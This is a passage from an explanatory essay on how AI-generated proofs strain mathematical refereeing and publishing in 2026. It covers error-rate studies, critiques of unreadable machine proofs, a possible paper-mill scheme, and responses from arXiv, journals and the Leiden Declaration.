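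This matches crowding out in the model, because the committee had a fixed number of reviewers and had to handle every submission. But the submissions assigned to one reviewer are a small sample, and a low-quality submission can still be valid.

### The case for alarm

Leslie Ann Goldberg, head of computer science at Oxford, warns in a press release reproduced in Silicon Reckoner that inaccurate AI-generated drafts are easy to produce. If wrong results fill the literature, she says, other authors will build on them and spread the errors.

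DeMillo and Lipton go much further in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026). In 1979 they and Alan Perlis argued that a proof is part of a social process in which mathematicians come to believe a theorem after reading its proof, criticizing it, generalizing it and absorbing it into their own work. All of this takes human attention. DeMillo and Lipton now argue that AI has cut the marginal cost of producing proofs to zero while attention remains finite. They call OpenAI's October release "industrial pollution of the mathematical ecosystem" and predict that human attention will not keep up with the work of separating signal from noise.

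Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result in the release cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. Producing results is still easier to scale up than checking them, because a company can buy more computing faster than anyone can train more specialists.

DeMillo and Lipton also warn of a "single point of collapse". A false lemma in a shared formal library can make every later result that uses the library worthless, and this becomes more likely as the number of unread proofs grows. Soundness bugs like those of summer 2026 show that the danger is real, but a corrected kernel can recheck a whole library of any size.

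They say that OpenAI's release forces mathematicians to act as unpaid content moderators, but they also insist that mathematicians have no obligation to read what a company puts on GitHub, a website for sharing code. These claims are in tension, because the release takes little of mathematicians' time if they ignore it. Bad papers crowd out good ones most directly when they join a queue that reviewers have to work through, as at SODA. A separate repository is less harmful, though claims about famous problems attract readers wherever they appear.

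*The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026) is about papers that may well be correct. Programmers use "technical debt" to mean the later work that hasty code creates. Henry Cohn, a mathematician at MIT, writes that current models are much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions. They often produce "math slop", full of elaborate calculations and unnecessary complications. It may contain new and important ideas, but reading it carefully can be awful. Human work often goes through such a stage too, but authors try not to leave it there.

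In Cohn's account, open problems depend on an exchange. The person who poses a problem gives others a promising direction, and whoever solves it helps the community understand the solution. Cohn spent years on a problem that Maryna Viazovska eventually solved, and he considers her solution a clear gain for himself too, because it opened up work he could contribute to. When a company publishes a solution that nobody can follow, others have to explain it, and they get less credit than the solver.

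#### Paper mills that sell correct papers

A paper mill is a business that writes fake research papers and sells the authorship. According to a study cited by Dolores-Cuenca (2026), in *A new type of paper mill*, mills account for at least 2% of submissions across all the sciences. Eric Dolores-Cuenca, a postdoc at Yonsei University, warns that AI could make a different kind of mill possible in mathematics:

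1. A program trained to recognize important questions produces a long list of them.
2. AI systems try to answer every question and succeed on a small percentage.
3. Another system formalizes the proofs, which removes the failures.
4. The mill sells the remaining papers to mathematicians, who publish them under their own names.

These papers would be correct, so better checking would not stop them. Software that detects AI writing would not help either, because a buyer can rewrite the text. Refereeing does not test whether authors understand their papers. The papers would harm hiring, promotion and grant decisions, which rely on publications to show what a person can do. Dolores-Cuenca presents this as a possibility, though some of the experts he consulted thought it plausible within a few years.

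### Whether recent papers contain more errors

Tim Gehrunger's post on Proofs and Prompts describes a study that found a falling error rate in recent papers. The rate should be rising if AI were filling the literature with wrong results. He and four co-authors at MathArena, a project that evaluates models on mathematics, had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems of 793 arXiv papers and search for explicit counterexamples to them. Each counterexample then went through a separate check and was sorted by severity.

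| Worst problem found | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.67% | 60.58% |
| Edge case: the intention is clear but the wording has a gap | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 5.95% | 1.46% |

Over a quarter of arXiv papers in the later period acknowledged the use of AI, yet every kind of error became less common. If both samples are representative of mathematics papers, the number of papers with a major error fell as well as the rate. About 240 of the 4,040 papers from January 2026 would have a major error (5.95%), compared with about 92 of the 6,307 papers from August (1.46%).

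The percentages for major errors correspond to 39 papers in the earlier period and two in the later one. If the true rate had stayed at 5.95%, a sample of 137 would contain two or fewer such papers about one time in a hundred, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the drop. But with only two cases, the later rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 5%.

Gehrunger thinks some authors had probably already run an AI check and fixed what it found. He adds that a model may also have more trouble finding errors in an argument that a model wrote. The first explanation is good news, but it makes the study harder to interpret, because authors who check their drafts with a similar model remove the errors that GPT-6.1 Sol can detect. Its error counts are then no longer an independent measure, and the errors it misses may be as common as before. It would help to separate the explanations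 if researchers compared papers that acknowledge AI use with papers that don't, or had specialists read a random sample from each period.

The method also detects only false theorems, because it searches for counterexamples. It cannot find an invalid proof of a true theorem, such as Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem, and it cannot easily test a claim about what happens as n grows without limit. The study examined papers posted on arXiv, and the worst of Kretschmer's pile may never have appeared there.

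The result is still the best available evidence on error rates, and it counts against the simplest version of the worry that wrong results will crowd out right ones. Easy AI checking has spread along with easy AI writing, so authors who care about correctness now have a filter they did not have in 2024. The filter does not catch errors by authors who do not care, such as those who never read their own SODA submission.

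### True results that nobody understands

Critics who speak of noise often mean true results. DeMillo and Lipton at one point grant that a formal proof is perfect and its statement faithful, then ask what use it is if nobody can read it. Tao and 24 other Fields medallists signed a declaration that describes solving problems as only a proxy for understanding and warns that mass-producing "true/false" statements could destroy fertile ground for new ideas.

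False results and results that nobody understands need different remedies. A better filter removes false papers but rightly lets through a correct proof that nobody understands. Only someone who explains the proof can solve that problem. Cohn's example is a human mathematician's work, Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the ABC conjecture in number theory. Cohn assumes for the sake of argument that the proof is valid, and points out that it has still had little impact because the mathematical community has not been able to understand it fully.

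#### Using a theorem without reading its proof

The main reply is that a machine-checked theorem can be useful before anyone has read the proof. For example, Epoch AI trusts any solution that passes Lean's checks in its test of AI systems on 68 open Erdős problems. It warns that its formal statements of the problems, 18 of which AI wrote, may contain errors. For results like these, the limit of 100 papers a month applies only to checking the statements.

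Mathematicians have always used theorems whose proofs they have not studied. Many published results assume that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and a proof of the hypothesis, even one that nobody understands, would make them all unconditional. DeMillo and Lipton anticipate this example and object that nobody systematically goes through mathematics removing such assumptions, and that the interesting knowledge in a conditional theorem is there whether or not the hypothesis is proved. This fairly describes what a specialist learns from the theorem, but someone who wants to rely on its conclusion needs to know that the assumption holds, which a formal proof would establish.

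A theorem used this way has to fit the purpose exactly. If a researcher needs it under a slightly weaker assumption, the statement doesn't help, and the researcher has to find out which steps of the proof use the original assumption. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, makes the similar point that a paper's main theorem sometimes matters less than a technique in the middle of a proof, which someone else later applies to an unrelated problem.

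Reading proofs can also change what mathematicians think a theorem is about. DeMillo and Lipton recall Euler's formula V − E + F = 2, which relates the numbers of corners, edges and faces of a solid with flat faces. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Euler assumed that solids have no holes or cavities, but V − E + F is 0 for a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of it. Mathematicians argued for another century before they had a rigorous definition of the solids that obey the formula. A proof checker given the right definition at the start would have accepted the theorem, but people found that definition by examining proofs and looking for exceptions.

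In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis describes the same kind of work from a researcher's side. Writing down and proving one of his theorems was straightforward. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it easy to express.

#### Whether AI proofs can be understood

AI proofs can contain ideas worth understanding. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects what mathematicians wrote in the first days after OpenAI's October release. Roman Sauer recognized one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two very different problems. The technique replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of the long-run behaviour of moving systems. Sauer called the solutions deeply creative and said he was stunned. One specialist's reaction to two results is weak evidence about the other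 370, but he would not have reacted this way to pure noise.

András Juhász of Oxford argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that mathematics should put advancing public knowledge and understanding ahead of giving researchers a rewarding journey. He compares proposals to keep AI away from certain problems to refusing a quick cure for cancer because researchers value the slow process of finding one. When a model produces a checkable proof that people can read, others can study and generalize the proof's techniques. His argument depends on the proof being readable, so it supports Sauer's two examples better than it supports a file with millions of lines of Lean.

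A correct but unexplained solution may also discourage people from looking for a more illuminating one. DeMillo and Lipton cite Tao's warning that undigested machine solutions "contaminate" mathematics in this way. But a historical example they give suggests that this is not inevitable. Mathematicians celebrated the elementary proof of the prime number theorem that Erdős and Atle Selberg found half a century after the theorem was first proved. Whether young mathematicians will still take on such work depends partly on whether employers reward it.

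### Rules, and who would pay for them

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) is the most widely supported set of proposals. Sixteen researchers wrote it, and it came out on 2 June after eight months of consultation. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

The declaration puts most of the burden on authors. It holds human authors solely responsible for the correctness of their papers, including anything AI contributed. It asks them to disclose the tools they used, give precise references and supply formal proofs where feasible and appropriate. It also suggests that professional organizations could require a human description of the central arguments, formal verification or an outside review before submission. An outside review saves specialists' time only if the reviewer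 would not otherwise have been refereeing, but the same few specialists would often have to do both.

None of this is binding. The declaration says that press releases and blog posts cannot replace peer review, but four months after it appeared, OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts on GitHub.

#### Disclosing the use of AI

SODA's call for papers for its 2027 meeting required authors to disclose how they had used AI, but Kretschmer judged the rule "effectively useless". It was vague, so only a few of the well-intentioned authors gave enough detail to be useful. Authors who broke it wasted a lot of reviewers' time and rarely faced any penalty. Kretschmer still wants journals and conferences to require disclosure, but in much more detail.

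Even under a clear disclosure rule, authors would have a reason to hide their use of AI. If readers discount every paper that mentions AI, the most careful authors lose readers to those who don't disclose it. Disclosure also doesn't show whether a proof is valid. It is more useful to a referee when authors state which parts a model wrote and how they checked them.

#### Checking before release

DeMillo and Lipton want whoever produces a result to show that it deserves attention. They challenge AI companies to choose a single theorem, submit an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and send someone to explain the result and answer questions. The society accepts all reasonable abstracts, so the company would have to make some effort, but nobody would have to referee a paper first. A talk can reveal whether the speaker understands the argument, and a bad one damages the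 company's reputation, but the audience won't have time to check whether a long proof is valid.

Gehrunger proposes an easier rule, that authors run an AI check before posting a manuscript. Many apparently do so already. His error rates are the closest any of these rules has to a measured result. First Proof's negative marks also discourage submitting work without checking it.

OpenAI checked its own October manuscripts but still had to withdraw some of them. DeMillo and Lipton mention reports that experts now screen selected manuscripts in advance, and they object that the company chooses these experts. An independent body could choose them instead, while the company still paid for their work.

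#### Limits and bans at arXiv

arXiv announced in May 2026 that it would suspend authors for a year if it found "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked a model's output. CERN Courier (2026) gives examples such as references to papers that do not exist, and comments left in by the model, like an instruction to fill in the real numbers. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that experts on research integrity welcomed the rule but doubted that anyone could police it at scale. The rule can catch authors who never read their own papers. A polished proof with one false lemma contains no such evidence.

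On 1 October, arXiv also limited each submitter to two new papers a month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Someone working at the pace Craven described would reach the monthly limit in a day. Even so, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions that October, 4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The limit may have prevented a larger rise.

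A limit of this kind helps moderators more than readers. Suppose it halves the 1,200 papers in the model, removing valid and invalid ones in equal proportion. Then 600 papers remain, 30 of them valid, and readers who check 100 still find five. Readers gain only if the removed papers are worse than average. That is plausible for papers from people who submit dozens a month, but less plausible for a careful author's third good result.

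Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit makes the pace of science depend on how much time volunteer moderators have. She also points out that rejected submissions count towards it, so an author can lose half a month's allowance to one moderator's decision. She is right that moderators are short of time, but if everything were let in, readers would be short of time instead.

#### Journals and referees

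Journals face the same pressure. Dahl (2026) reports that journals using ScholarOne, a widely used manuscript-handling system, received 33% more submissions in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The year before, the increase was 17%. Many journals and publishers have adopted guidelines on disclosing AI use, but these do not increase the number of referees.

Craven explains why the number of referees will not grow with the number of papers. Mathematicians referee other people's work partly because others referee theirs, but an AI system that writes papers does not referee any in return. Editors will also avoid asking people they think merely pass on AI output, so the remaining experts will get more requests.

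He asks why AI output should go to journals at all. A journal's approval helps people get jobs and promotions, which an AI company does not need. A press release serves the company better. Keeping fully AI-generated papers out of journals would save referees' time for authors whose careers depend on it. But editors would have to recognize such papers, and even experts sometimes failed to do so at SODA.

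#### Public review sites

People could post AI proofs in a separate place where anyone can examine them. Marco Trombetti, a professor in Naples, built ProofForum for this purpose in the summer of 2026. Visitors can point out gaps, suggest repairs, note that a result is already known or certify that a proof appears correct. The site is also meant to record failed attempts so that other people don't repeat the same computation.

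As an experiment, Trombetti posted AI-generated solutions to problems from the Kourovka Notebook, a long-running collection of open problems in group theory, on a public site without checking every detail himself. The site is new, so it is not yet clear whether enough people will read them. The Erdős problem database is a discouraging precedent, since many AI submissions there had no expert willing to vouch for them. Posting proofs on a public site keeps unread ones out of the journals' queue, but it still relies on volunteers to read them.

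Trombetti thinks that someone who turns fifty pages of AI output into a clear five-page argument has made a real intellectual contribution and should get credit for it. He thinks a site could record separately who generated a proof, who verified it and who explained it. Cohn expects the norms about credit to change, perhaps quickly. For credit to attract readers, hiring committees would have to count a good explanation of somebody else's theorem as research.
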